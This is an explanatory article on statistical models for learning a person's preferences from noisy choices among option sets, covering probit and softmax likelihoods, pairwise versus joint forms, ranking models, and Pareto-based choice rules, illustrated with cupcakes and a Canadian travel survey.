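# Learning a person's preferences from noisy choices among sets of options

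## Choices, option sets and hidden values

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what a person values from her choices and predicts what she would choose next. The learner can't observe her values directly, so it uses a record of the options she had and which ones she took. Some of those choices are mistakes, and sometimes she takes several options because none is clearly best. Psychologists built the first such models to measure judgments of things like handwriting, and economists later used them to forecast how many people would ride a new train.

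*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) illustrates the task with cupcakes. Alice tastes three plates of cupcakes that differ only in how much butter they contain, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks her favourites from each plate.

| Option set A | Chosen set C(A) | Rejected set R(A) |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 0.25, 0.5} | {0.25, 0.5} | {0} |
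| {0.4, 0.5, 0.6} | {0.4, 0.5, 0.6} | empty |
| {0, 0.1, 0.2} | {0.2} | {0, 0.1} |

The option set A contains the options available to a person on one occasion. The chosen set C(A) contains the options she picks, and the rejected set R(A) contains the rest. Benavoli and Azzimonti assume that she always picks at least one option, though real shoppers often pick nothing. Under this assumption, Alice may pick one cupcake from a plate or all of them, but she can't leave them all.

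The learner tries to infer Alice's utility, a number u(x) for how much she values each option x. She prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). For a finite collection of options, such numbers exist whenever her preferences meet two conditions. First, if she prefers x to y, she does not also prefer y to x. Second, if she prefers x to y, then any third option z is either worse than x or better than y, or both. If Alice never makes mistakes, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choices as 1, 2 and 300. Once a model allows for mistakes, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because people mix up options with similar utilities more often than options with very different ones.

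### What follows from a rejection, and from a joint pick

Alice leaves the butterless cupcake on the first plate. The learner can conclude that at least one other cupcake on that plate is better for her, but cannot tell whether it is the one with 0.25 butter, the one with 0.5, or both. Alice does not have to say which. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, consider this an advantage of the format because it makes choices easy for people to express.

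On the third plate, Alice picks only 0.2, so each of the rejected options, 0 and 0.1, is worse than something on the plate. They cannot each be worse than the other, so at least one is worse than 0.2. If the other is worse than that one, it is also worse than 0.2. A single pick therefore shows that the chosen option is better than everything else in the set. On the second plate, Alice rejects nothing, so the learner gets no "better than" fact.

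When Alice picks more than one cupcake from a plate, the learner can interpret her choice in two ways. The traditional interpretation is that she is indifferent between the cupcakes she picked. Each is at least as good as everything else on the plate, so they must have equal utility. Under this strong assumption, the first plate implies that cupcakes 0.25 and 0.5 have equal utility, and the second implies the same for 0.4 and 0.5, so 0.25 and 0.4 must also have equal utility. The learner must then predict that Alice would take both if offered only those two.

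On the other reading, Alice cannot compare some of the cupcakes. She may care about both taste and softness, and one cupcake may taste better while another is softer. As an invented example, the scores for taste and softness could be (1, 1) for the 0.25 cupcake, (2, 2) for 0.4 and (3, 0) for 0.5. Alice cannot rank 0.5 against either of the others, because it tastes better but is less soft. She would still choose 0.4 alone if she saw only 0.25 and 0.4, because 0.4 is better on both measures. The joint picks in the table are the same under both readings, but the predictions for the next plate differ.

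Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga trace incomparability to two causes. The person may have several utilities that conflict, as when a laptop buyer wants both speed and low weight. Or she may lack knowledge, as when the buyer does not yet know whether she will use the machine for simulations or for office work. They model both cases with several hidden utilities in place of one. Alice may also have taken everything on her second plate because 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 taste nearly alike. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) treat that case separately in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A single utility is enough to model it, and Alice declines to choose because the differences are too small for her to notice. A learner cannot tell which of these explanations is right from one plate on which she took everything.

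### From choices to beliefs about utilities

Several different utilities could explain the same choices, so the learner needs to assign probabilities to them and update those probabilities as it observes more choices. The standard method is Bayes' rule, most of which can be understood from a toy example with two hypotheses.

Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses about Alice, that her utility rises with butter or that it falls with butter. Before seeing any choices, the learner gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, which is called the prior. The learner also needs a rule that connects utilities to choices. Suppose that when Alice picks one cupcake out of three, she picks the one with the highest utility for her with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

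Now she picks 0.2 from {0, 0.1, 0.2}. If she likes butter, the probability of that pick was 0.8. If she dislikes it, the probability was 0.1. These two numbers are likelihoods: a likelihood is the probability a model gives to the observed choices, supposing that the utilities had certain values. They do not add up to 1 and have no need to, because each belongs to a different supposition about Alice. To get the posterior, which is the learner's belief after the data, multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total:

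$$P(H \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(H)\,P(\text{choice} \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(\text{choice} \mid H')}$$

| Hypothesis H | Prior | Likelihood of picking 0.2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rises with butter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Utility falls with butter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The starting belief matters, especially early on. A learner that began 90% sure that Alice dislikes butter would be only 53% sure after the same pick. The posterior serves as the prior for the next plate. Each time Alice picks 0.2 from this set, the odds in favour of "likes butter" grow by a factor of eight, and each time she picks 0 they shrink by the same factor. A pick of 0.1 leaves the odds unchanged, since its probability is 0.1 under both accounts.

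Real models replace the two hypotheses with every utility function the modeller is willing to consider, often infinitely many. Alice has never tasted a cupcake with 0.45 butter, so the learner can predict her choice only if it assumes in its prior that cupcakes with similar amounts of butter have similar utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti encode this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For a new plate, the learner averages over the posterior to get a probability for each set of cupcakes she might pick.

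A prior of this kind also affects how to read a joint pick, because it spreads belief over a continuum of values and so gives zero probability to two cupcakes having *exactly* equal utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that if the data require an exact tie, the denominator in Bayes' rule becomes zero and there is no posterior. Anyone using these priors therefore has a practical reason, separate from the question of which reading best describes Alice, to treat joint picks as incomparability or as differences too small to notice.

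### Why the model must leave room for mistakes

The simplest likelihood assumes that people choose without error, which makes it unusable for real people. It equals 1 if the utilities would produce exactly the observed choices and 0 otherwise.

To compare the two accounts of Alice again, suppose she chooses from {0, 0.1, 0.2} ten times. She picks 0.2 nine times and 0 once, because she was talking and reached for the wrong cupcake. Under the rule with an error rate of two in ten, the odds that she likes butter are still about 17 million to one. Under the error-free rule, the one slip gives "likes butter" a likelihood of zero and the other nine picks give "dislikes butter" a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

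A second example in the tutorial contains a worse failure because, unlike the previous one, it is not visible. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate Alice's answers to 19 questions about which of two room temperatures she prefers. Her true utility puts 19 degrees above both 15 and 21, but with errors added, she states that she prefers both 15 and 21 to 19 degrees. All 19 answers happen to fit a single ranking of the temperatures, so a learner that assumes error-free answers would run normally. Every utility function it kept would put 19 degrees below 15 and 21, and the true one would have probability zero. More data could not change this, because each update multiplies the existing probability.

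The fix is to use a likelihood that tolerates errors, where the probability of a wrong answer is small when the utilities are far apart and approaches one half when they are close. With such a likelihood and 40 comparisons, Benavoli and Azzimonti correctly inferred, with near certainty, that Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18. Tolerating errors does little harm if she turns out to be consistent. They prove that the tolerant likelihood becomes the error-free one as the noise scale (how large a difference in utility must be before she reliably answers correctly) shrinks towards zero.

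Nobody can check Alice's taste in butter against an outside standard. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this point in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), where he noted that the proportions in his method counted similar judgments, not correct ones. In these models, a "mistake" is therefore a choice that goes against the utilities that best explain her choices as a whole. Even if Alice really did want a butterless cupcake that one time, the model still counts that choice as a mistake.

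### Where the models come from

An observer shown the same pair of handwriting samples on different days will sometimes reverse his verdict. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone concluded from such reversals that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a usual value. He could then use the verdicts to infer how far apart two samples lie on the observer's hidden scale, since a more even split means they are closer together.

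According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, the economist Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. The theory concerns the conditions choices must meet before anyone can infer utilities from them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed, as an axiom for choices that vary, that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is in the set. This property, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, greatly simplifies the mathematics, but people's choices do not always satisfy it.

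The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a forecasting tool, which he published in 1974. He tried it on BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team used a survey of individual travellers to predict 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that his team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show that a choice model has the right utilities.

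McFadden's models usually made utility a weighted sum of features such as cost and travel time. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani dropped that restriction in 2005 by using a Gaussian process, which tracks the learner's uncertainty and lets utility both rise and fall as a feature increases. Their model still learned from pairs of options with one winner each.

Learning from picks of any size is more recent. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, explain why the obvious extensions of a single utility fall short. If the person always takes the top k options, k is fixed in advance, but Alice took two cupcakes, then three, then one. If she takes everything above a threshold, a cut-off between 0.1 and 0.2 fits her three plates, but then whether she takes a cupcake doesn't depend on what else is on the plate, and she would take nothing from a plate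 of {0, 0.1}. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier instead give each option several utilities and have the person keep every option that no other option beats outright. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (2021) applied the same approach to choice in optimisation problems, and the 2023 paper by Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga combined it with Gaussian processes and an allowance for error.

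AI systems that learn from people face the problem in Alice's cupcake example at a larger scale, because they see what a person does but not why. In the formal model of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant observes the human's action in every round but never the preference behind it. Developers of language models commonly ask people to name the better of two answers, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that a person who must name a winner between answers she cannot compare will look error-prone to the learner, even if she has made no mistake.

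## Picking one option with random error

The toy rule for Alice's cupcakes gave every wrong pick a probability of 0.1, whether the wrong cupcake was almost as good as the best one or much worse. In a random utility model, the probability of an error depends on the utilities. Each time Alice chooses, every option x gets a score equal to its utility u(x) plus a new random amount of noise v(x), and she picks the option with the highest score. The noise represents anything that affects that choice but does not appear in the data, such as a passing mood or a mistake in judging how a cupcake tastes.

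The choice probabilities then depend on the distribution of the noise. Modellers mostly use the normal distribution, as Thurstone did, or the Gumbel distribution, which gives the softmax rule.

### Gaussian noise on a pair of options

Suppose Alice chooses between two cupcakes, x and y, and the noise on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. She picks x when u(x) + v(x) is greater than u(y) + v(y), which is the same as saying that v(y) − v(x) is less than u(x) − u(y). The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore √2 times σ, which gives

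$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z), the normal distribution function, is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Statisticians call this choice probability the probit likelihood. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.76 and a gap of 2 gives 0.92.

Some papers leave out the √2. In their 2023 paper on choice functions, Benavoli and colleagues divide the gap by σ alone, so their σ measures the noise in a comparison rather than the noise on each option. When Alice only sees pairs, this is a change of units, because noise of 1 on each option gives noise of 1.41 on the comparison. But putting a per-option σ of 1 into their formula would give a probability of 0.84 for a gap of 1, instead of the correct 0.76. Choices also cannot separate σ from the size of the utilities,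 since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so modellers often set σ to 1.

### Gumbel noise and the softmax rule

Gaussian noise gives no simple formula for the probability of choosing each option when there are three or more, but Gumbel noise does. The Gumbel curve looks like a normal curve with a longer tail on the right, and a draw from it falls below v with probability exp(−e^(−v)).

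Benavoli and Azzimonti derive the formula as follows. Suppose the score of option s comes out at t. A rival with utility u_j scores below t with probability exp(−e^(u_j − t)). The draws are independent, so the probability that all the rivals score below t is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials just adds up their exponents. The probability density of s scoring exactly t contains a term of the same kind, which joins the sum. Averaging over all possible values of t gives

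$$P(s) = \int e^{u_s - t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_j e^{u_j}\Big)\,dt = \frac{e^{u_s}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If Alice chooses among three cupcakes with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she picks the cupcakes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To use a different noise scale, the modeller divides the utilities by that scale before taking exponentials.

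| Noise scale | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

For two options, the softmax rule reduces to the logistic function of the utility gap, 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 1 gives 0.731, not far from the probit value. The two models differ more when the gap is large. If both kinds of noise have the standard deviation of a standard Gumbel distribution, an option that trails by 8 is chosen about once in 3,000 times under Gumbel noise and about once in 190,000 under Gaussian noise. A single bizarre choice therefore changes a probit learner's beliefs much more than a logistic learner's, although neither model includes slips unrelated to utility.

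Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a 1977 theorem by the psychologist John Yellott, who proved that Gumbel noise is the only kind that produces the softmax rule if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution. The theorem requires sets of at least three options. Flipping the Gumbel curve so that its long tail is on the left changes the probabilities for larger sets but not for pairs. Someone who only asks Alice about pairs therefore could not tell the two kinds of noise apart.

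Luce reached the same formula without mentioning noise. His axiom about odds, usually called the Choice Axiom, is equivalent to saying that the probability of picking an option from a large set equals the probability of picking anything from a smaller group containing it, times the probability of picking the option from that group alone. In the cupcake example, Alice picks one of the best two with probability 0.910, and she picks the best from those two alone with probability 0.731. The product, 0.665, is the probability that she picks the best from the full set. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates Luce's theorem that choices follow the softmax rule for some set of utilities exactly when the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being picked over any other.

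One objection to requiring that every option have some chance is that it lets people choose plainly worse options. If Alice's plate held ten cupcakes with utility 0 instead of one, the softmax rule predicts that she would take one of those ten about half the time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the Choice Axiom alone permits a stricter rule, in which the person applies softmax only to the options that tie for best. A learner using that rule would again be unable to explain any choice as a mistake.

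### One pick from three: one event or two wins?

When Alice takes one cupcake from a plate of three, a learner can treat her pick as a single event in which that cupcake had the highest score, or as two separate wins, one over each rejected cupcake. The two approaches give the same probabilities for two cupcakes but different ones for three, and published models use both.

The pairwise form multiplies the probabilities of the separate wins. Benavoli and colleagues arrive at it when they reduce their model to a single utility. If o is the chosen option and v stands for each rejected one in turn, the likelihood is

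$$\prod_{v \in R(A)} \Phi\left(\frac{u(o)-u(v)}{\sigma}\right)$$

The joint form comes from Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization*. They wanted to find the best version of a product from people's favourites in small batches, as when a food company has to test all its samples while they are fresh. In the joint form, the winner has one noise value w, which counts in every comparison:

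$$\int \prod_{v \in R(A)} \Phi\left(\frac{u(o)+w-u(v)}{\sigma}\right) N(w;0,\sigma^2)\,dw$$

For a fixed w, the rejected options' noise values are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The integral then averages this product over all values of w, weighted by how likely each one is. When the noise is Gumbel, the joint form becomes the softmax rule.

If three cupcakes are equally good, each should be chosen a third of the time, which is what the joint form gives. The pairwise form gives each cupcake a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the three probabilities add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The pairwise result is too low because the two wins are not independent. A cupcake that beats one of the others probably had a high random error, which raises its chance of beating the third from 1/2 to 2/3.

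The missing quarter is the probability of a cycle. If Alice compared each of the three pairs with fresh noise, then in two of the eight equally likely outcomes the first cupcake would beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first, or the reverse. No cupcake wins both its comparisons in a cycle, so the pairwise form doesn't assign that probability to any pick.

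The table shows both forms for utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The Gaussian rows use noise of 1 on each option, and the Gaussian product includes the √2.

| Form | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, Gumbel noise (softmax) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Pairwise, logistic | 0.644 | 0.197 | 0.032 | 0.873 |
| Joint, Gaussian noise | 0.729 | 0.224 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Pairwise, Gaussian | 0.700 | 0.182 | 0.019 | 0.902 |

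The pairwise form is too low in every column, and by the largest factor for the worst cupcake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the pairwise form can never exceed the joint form, because a higher w helps the winner in every comparison at once. But their paper and its published supplement print both forms with the same σ, which makes the inequality fail. With σ = 1, for example, the pairwise form gives the best cupcake 0.82 and the joint form gives it 0.73. The inequality holds once the pairwise form includes the √2, because averaging a single comparison over w widens the noise by that factor. Siivola and colleagues, who use the same inequality to speed up their calculations, combine the noise of both options in each term.

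### Where the errors come from

Benavoli and colleagues connect the two forms to different explanations of why people err. For the pairwise form, the explanation is that Alice's utilities don't fluctuate, but she has trouble telling similar options apart, so each comparison can go wrong separately when she has to pick one. For the joint form, it is that something disturbs the value of the option itself. For example, if one cupcake stayed in the oven too long, it will do worse against every other cupcake on the plate.

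Their example is a laptop buyer who can read the exact specifications, so noise in observing a laptop makes little sense, but two similar laptops may still be hard to tell apart. They consider neither explanation correct in general and warn that a learner that assumes the wrong one may reach a biased posterior.

The laptop example supports the idea that comparisons can go wrong separately, but the pairwise form still fails as a model of a single pick. A buyer who compares three laptops and finds a cycle still has to buy one, and the pairwise form has no rule for choosing it. Suppose she repeats the comparisons until one laptop beats both others. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and logistic errors, she would then pick them with probabilities 0.738, 0.225 and 0.037, which are the pairwise values divided by their total. The total depends on the utilities, so a learner that leaves out the division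 has the wrong likelihood even if it explains her errors correctly.

### How false independence distorts the posterior

Suppose Alice picks many times from the same three cupcakes, and the learner can give each cupcake any utility. In the logistic pairwise form, each pick counts as a win over both of the other cupcakes. The best fit then sets the utility gap between any two cupcakes to the logarithm of the ratio of their pick counts. The softmax rule has the same best fit. If Alice's choices follow the softmax rule, a learner using either method will therefore find the right utilities with enough data. If she instead compares pairs and starts over after a cycle, either learner will estimate true utilities of 2, 1 and 0 as 3, 1.81 and 0.

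However, the pairwise learner becomes too confident because it counts one pick as several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, that Alice's utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or that they are all equal, and she picks the first cupcake ten times in a row. Under the softmax rule, each pick multiplies the odds in favour of unequal utilities by 2.0, so ten picks multiply them by about 1,000. In the pairwise form, each pick multiplies the odds by 2.6, so ten picks multiply them by about 13,000.

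The size of this error depends on how many options there are. The width of a posterior depends mainly on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, since a sharper peak rules out more nearby utilities. For n equally good options, a single pick adds a curvature of 1/n under the softmax rule and 1/2 under the logistic pairwise form. The pairwise learner therefore behaves as if it had n/2 times as many picks as it has, which makes its error bars 18% too narrow with three options and less than half the correct width with ten.

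The distortion is worse when the same noise persists across many comparisons. In a simulation of Alice's preferred room temperature, Benavoli and Azzimonti drew one noise value for each whole-degree temperature from 10 to 25 degrees, as if draughts in the house made some of them feel better or worse. They used the resulting fixed scores to answer 80 different pairwise questions. A model that included the shared noise recovered a reasonable preference curve with wide error bars. A model that assumed fresh noise in each comparison fitted its curve to the noise, and its error bars were too narrow. The 80 answers all came from one set of scores, so they never contradicted each other and showed none of the inconsistency that would normally reveal noise.

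Siivola and colleagues saw overconfidence in an example with one pick per batch. After two batches, their fast method, which uses the pairwise form, gave a narrower posterior than the slow sampling method they used as a reference. The fast method also approximates the posterior as Gaussian, so the pairwise form may not be the only cause.

The pairwise form is still reasonable for separate answers. If Alice compares two cupcakes on Monday and two on Tuesday, the model can draw new noise for each comparison, even if one cupcake appears on both days. If no option appears in more than one comparison, the two Gaussian models are equivalent.

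### Rankings as repeated picks

Alice might rank all three cupcakes instead of just picking one. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks: she takes her favourite, then her favourite of those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows the softmax rule. If π₁ is the option in first place, π₂ the one in second place, and d the number of options, the probability of the ranking is

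$$P(\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d-1} \frac{e^{u_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{d} e^{u_{\pi_j}}}$$

For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, Alice gives the correct ranking with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 and the reverse ranking with probability 0.090 × 0.269 = 0.024. If she stops after her first pick, the probability is just the first factor, which is given by the ordinary softmax rule. Partial rankings work the same way, with fewer factors.

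With Gumbel noise, a ranking has the same probability whether Alice scores every cupcake once and sorts them by score, or repeatedly picks the best remaining cupcake with fresh noise each time. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, trace this result, which economists call the exploded logit, to work from the early 1980s. The result doesn't hold for Gaussian noise, so Benavoli and Azzimonti treat the noise values as extra unknowns and infer them along with the utilities. They tested both models on simulated rankings of brownies, fruit cake and ice cream from 50 days of the year. For every day of the year, both models ranked the desserts correctly by average estimated utility.

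The probability of a ranking also depends on whether Alice builds it from the top or the bottom. Suppose she ranks the best cupcake first, the worst second and the middle one last. This ranking has probability 0.179 if she starts from the top. If she starts by removing the cupcake she likes least, applying the same softmax rule to what she dislikes, the probability is 0.216. A learner that sees only the finished list has to assume one procedure or the other.

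Splitting a ranking into pairs causes the same problem as splitting a pick. A ranking of six options consists of five picks but contains 15 pairs. For Alice's three cupcakes, multiplying the three logistic pair probabilities gives 0.471 for the correct ranking, which is close to the Plackett-Luce value. For the reverse ranking it gives 0.009, about a third of the Plackett-Luce value.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless use pairs, for practical reasons. They study customers of an online wine shop and assume that customers who have bought one category of wine but not another prefer the category they bought. A customer who has bought three of ten categories therefore provides 21 comparisons, although the model has only ten random terms for her, one for each category. They need a method that can handle very many comparisons by sampling a few at a time. Their recommendations for new purchases were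 better than a list of the most popular wines. A recommendation depends more on the order of the estimated utilities than on the width of the error bars.

Asking for a full ranking may not be worth the extra effort if the goal is only to find the best option. Siivola and colleagues compared ranking four options with picking the best of four, on six standard test functions. The method for choosing which options to show next affected performance more than the type of answer did.

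### Travel choices between Montreal and Toronto

Benavoli and Azzimonti applied these models to a survey of how people travelled between Montreal and Toronto by train, plane, bus or car. For each trip, the data contain the cost, the time in the vehicle, the time outside it and the frequency of service. They used 679 choices by travellers who had the same recorded income and whose trips started or ended in a large city. They converted each choice into pairwise preferences, so a traveller who drove was recorded as preferring the car to the plane, the bus and the train. They then used the pairwise form with Gaussian noise.

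They trained each model on 70% of the choices, had it predict the rest and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Pairwise wins, utility as a weighted sum of the features | 84% |
| Pairwise wins, utility as a smooth curved function of the features | 90% |
| Choice from the whole set, same curved function | 90% |

Allowing a curved utility raised accuracy by six percentage points. With a weighted sum, an extra hour in the vehicle lowers the traveller's utility by the same amount whether the trip takes two hours or six, and these travellers apparently did not choose that way. The third model can also learn from people who pick several options, but nobody in this survey did. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the third model is equivalent to the pairwise model in that case, so their matching scores don't show whether the pairwise or the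 joint form is better.

Another part of their analysis provides a little evidence on that question. After putting the features on a common scale, they also fitted the weighted sum with mlogit, a standard economics package that uses the softmax rule by default. It gave weights of −0.65 for cost, −2.24 for time in the vehicle and −0.95 for time outside it. Their own method gives a variance for each weight, and the square roots of these variances are 0.36, 1.39 and 0.56. The softmax weights are 1.6 to 1.8 times as large in magnitude, which is roughly what the two models' different noise scales would produce. The joint and pairwise fits therefore agree closely on what matters to travellers, as the calculation for Alice's cupcakes would suggest. Neither fit showed a clear effect of frequency.

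A fitted model can also estimate what would happen if the options changed. For one trip, the train took 109 minutes, plus 65 minutes outside the vehicle, and cost 38.15. Benavoli and Azzimonti cut these times to 30 and 40 minutes and raised the cost to 50, which gave the train about the same utility as the car in the weighted-sum model.

The accuracy figures are hard to judge because Benavoli and Azzimonti do not report how often a simple guess, such as always predicting the most popular mode, would have been right. Accuracy also depends only on which option the model ranks first. A model that gave the car a probability of 0.51 would score the same as one that gave it 0.99, so these figures could not show the overconfidence that comes from treating one choice as three wins.

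The noise also means something different here than in Alice's case. The model fits one utility function to all 679 choices, so if one traveller hates flying and another enjoys it, their disagreement counts as random error even if neither made a mistake. Benavoli and Azzimonti found a sign of such differences when they combined three other income groups. The model predicted 86% of choices correctly when all three groups had the same spread of utilities relative to the noise, and 88% when each group had its own.

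## Picking several options and rejecting the rest

Every traveller between Montreal and Toronto chose one way to travel, but Alice took two cupcakes from one plate and three from another. A random utility model with a single utility cannot select several options at once, because the noise breaks every tie and leaves one option with the highest score. Models with several utilities can, but they need a rule for turning the utilities into a chosen set.

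### Dominance and two rules for choosing

Suppose Alice cares about taste and softness, and four cupcakes have these utilities for her:

| Cupcake | Taste | Softness |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 3 | 0 |
| Airy | 0 | 3 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 |
| Plain | 1 | 1 |

One option dominates another when it is better on every utility. The only case of dominance in the table is the balanced cupcake over the plain one. The rich cupcake tastes better than the plain one but is less soft, so those two are incomparable.

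Under the Pareto rule, Alice picks every option that no other option in the set dominates. From {rich, balanced, plain}, she takes the rich and the balanced cupcakes and leaves the plain one.

Under the best-on-one rule, she picks every option that is best in the set on at least one utility. From {rich, airy, balanced} she picks the rich cupcake for its taste and the airy one for its softness. She leaves the balanced cupcake, which comes second on both. Under the Pareto rule she would pick all three, since neither the rich nor the airy cupcake dominates the balanced one.

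With d utilities, the two rules are

$$C_{\text{Pareto}}(A)=\{o\in A:\ \text{no } v\in A \text{ has } u_i(v)>u_i(o) \text{ for every } i\}$$

$$C_{\text{best-on-one}}(A)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{d}\ \arg\max_{o\in A}\,u_i(o)$$

Leaving ties aside, an option that is best on at least one utility cannot be dominated by another option. So for the same utilities, the best-on-one rule never picks an option that the Pareto rule rejects.

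Which rule is more plausible depends on what Alice is doing. If she is making a shortlist to think about later, she may reject only the cupcakes that are clearly worse than another, as in the Pareto rule. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention that she might instead be choosing cupcakes to share with friends. If each utility is one friend's taste and she takes every friend's favourite, she follows the best-on-one rule and rejects a cupcake that is everyone's second choice. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) describes a third situation, in which each ranking is a way of weighing her values that she has not ruled out. She is then willing to take any cupcake that comes first in at least one ranking, an idea Stewart traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

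Definitions of dominance vary slightly. In *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, an option dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The difference matters only when two options tie exactly on a utility, which Gaussian process priors rule out.

### Which choices each rule can produce

A learner sees choices, not utilities, so it helps to know which patterns of choice each rule could generate. The answer depends on three consistency conditions:

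- **Chernoff:** if Alice picks an option from a set, she also picks it from any smaller set that contains it.
- **Expansion:** if she picks an option from each of two sets, she also picks it from the two sets combined.
- **Aizerman:** if someone takes away only options that she rejected, she does not start picking any of the other options she rejected.

If a person's choices satisfy both the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions, removing options she rejected doesn't change what she picks. The Chernoff condition means she still picks everything she picked before, and the Aizerman condition means she picks nothing new.

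The Pareto rule satisfies all three. It satisfies Chernoff because removing options cannot create a new one that dominates her pick. It satisfies Expansion because if nothing in either set dominates an option, nothing in the combined set does. For Aizerman, suppose the option that dominates a rejected cupcake is itself rejected. Then something dominates that option too, and so on. Because the set is finite and dominance cannot be circular, this chain ends at a chosen option, which dominates everything below it. Every rejected option is therefore dominated by some chosen option, so removing rejected options does not change what she chooses.

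The best-on-one rule satisfies Chernoff, because an option that is best on taste in a large set is also best on taste in any smaller set that contains it. It satisfies Aizerman, because removing rejected options doesn't change which options are best. But it can violate Expansion. From {rich, balanced}, Alice takes both cupcakes, since the balanced one is softer. From {airy, balanced}, she takes both, since the balanced one tastes better. From all three, she rejects the balanced cupcake, because the rich one tastes better and the airy one is softer.

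*Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) gives a unified account of how these conditions relate to the rules. The Pareto rule can explain a person's choices with some collection of rankings if and only if the choices satisfy Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman. The best-on-one rule can explain them with some collection of rankings if and only if they satisfy Chernoff and Aizerman. The best-on-one rule can therefore reproduce any pattern of choices that the Pareto rule can, though it may need more utilities. Moulin wrote that none of his main results was original, and Stewart also credits the best-on-one result to a 1981 paper by Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski.

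Some patterns of choice fit neither rule. In one of Stewart's examples, a person takes both options from every pair but only x from {x, y, z}. She rejected z from the full set, so removing it should not change her choice, yet from {x, y} she also takes y. This violates Aizerman's condition, and adding more utilities would not help. A learner that uses either rule has to treat at least one of these choices as a mistake.

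*Theory Choice_Functions*, a computer-checked treatment of these conditions in the Archive of Formal Proofs, also calls the Chernoff condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This is confusing because Luce's property of the same name concerns the odds of picking one option over another, whereas the Chernoff condition concerns which options a person picks when she makes no errors.

### The Pareto likelihood, factor by factor

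To check a chosen set against the Pareto rule, the learner needs only two tests:

1. No chosen option dominates another chosen option.
2. For each rejected option, at least one chosen option dominates it.

The second test can leave out the other rejected options because of the chain argument above. It has to allow for any of the chosen options being the reason Alice rejected the cupcake, since she does not say which one it was.

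If Alice made no errors, the likelihood would be 1 when her choice passed both tests and 0 otherwise. To allow for errors, Benavoli and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison with a probability. The statement "o is better than v on utility i" becomes Φ((u_i(o) − u_i(v))/σ), the probit error model for pairs, with σ as the noise in a comparison. They multiply these probabilities across the utilities, which treats the errors on taste and softness as independent. The result is the probability that o appears to Alice to dominate v:

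$$D(o,v)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Phi\left(\frac{u_i(o)-u_i(v)}{\sigma}\right)$$

For two chosen options, there are three possibilities: o dominates v, v dominates o, or neither does. Alice keeps both only in the last case, so each pair of chosen options contributes the factor

$$1-D(o,v)-D(v,o)$$

With one utility, this factor is always zero because Φ(z) and Φ(−z) add up to 1, so a single joint pick rules out a one-utility model. For two cupcakes that are equally good on everything, the factor is 1/2 with two utilities and 15/16 with five. Models with many utilities therefore make joint picks likely even between identical options.

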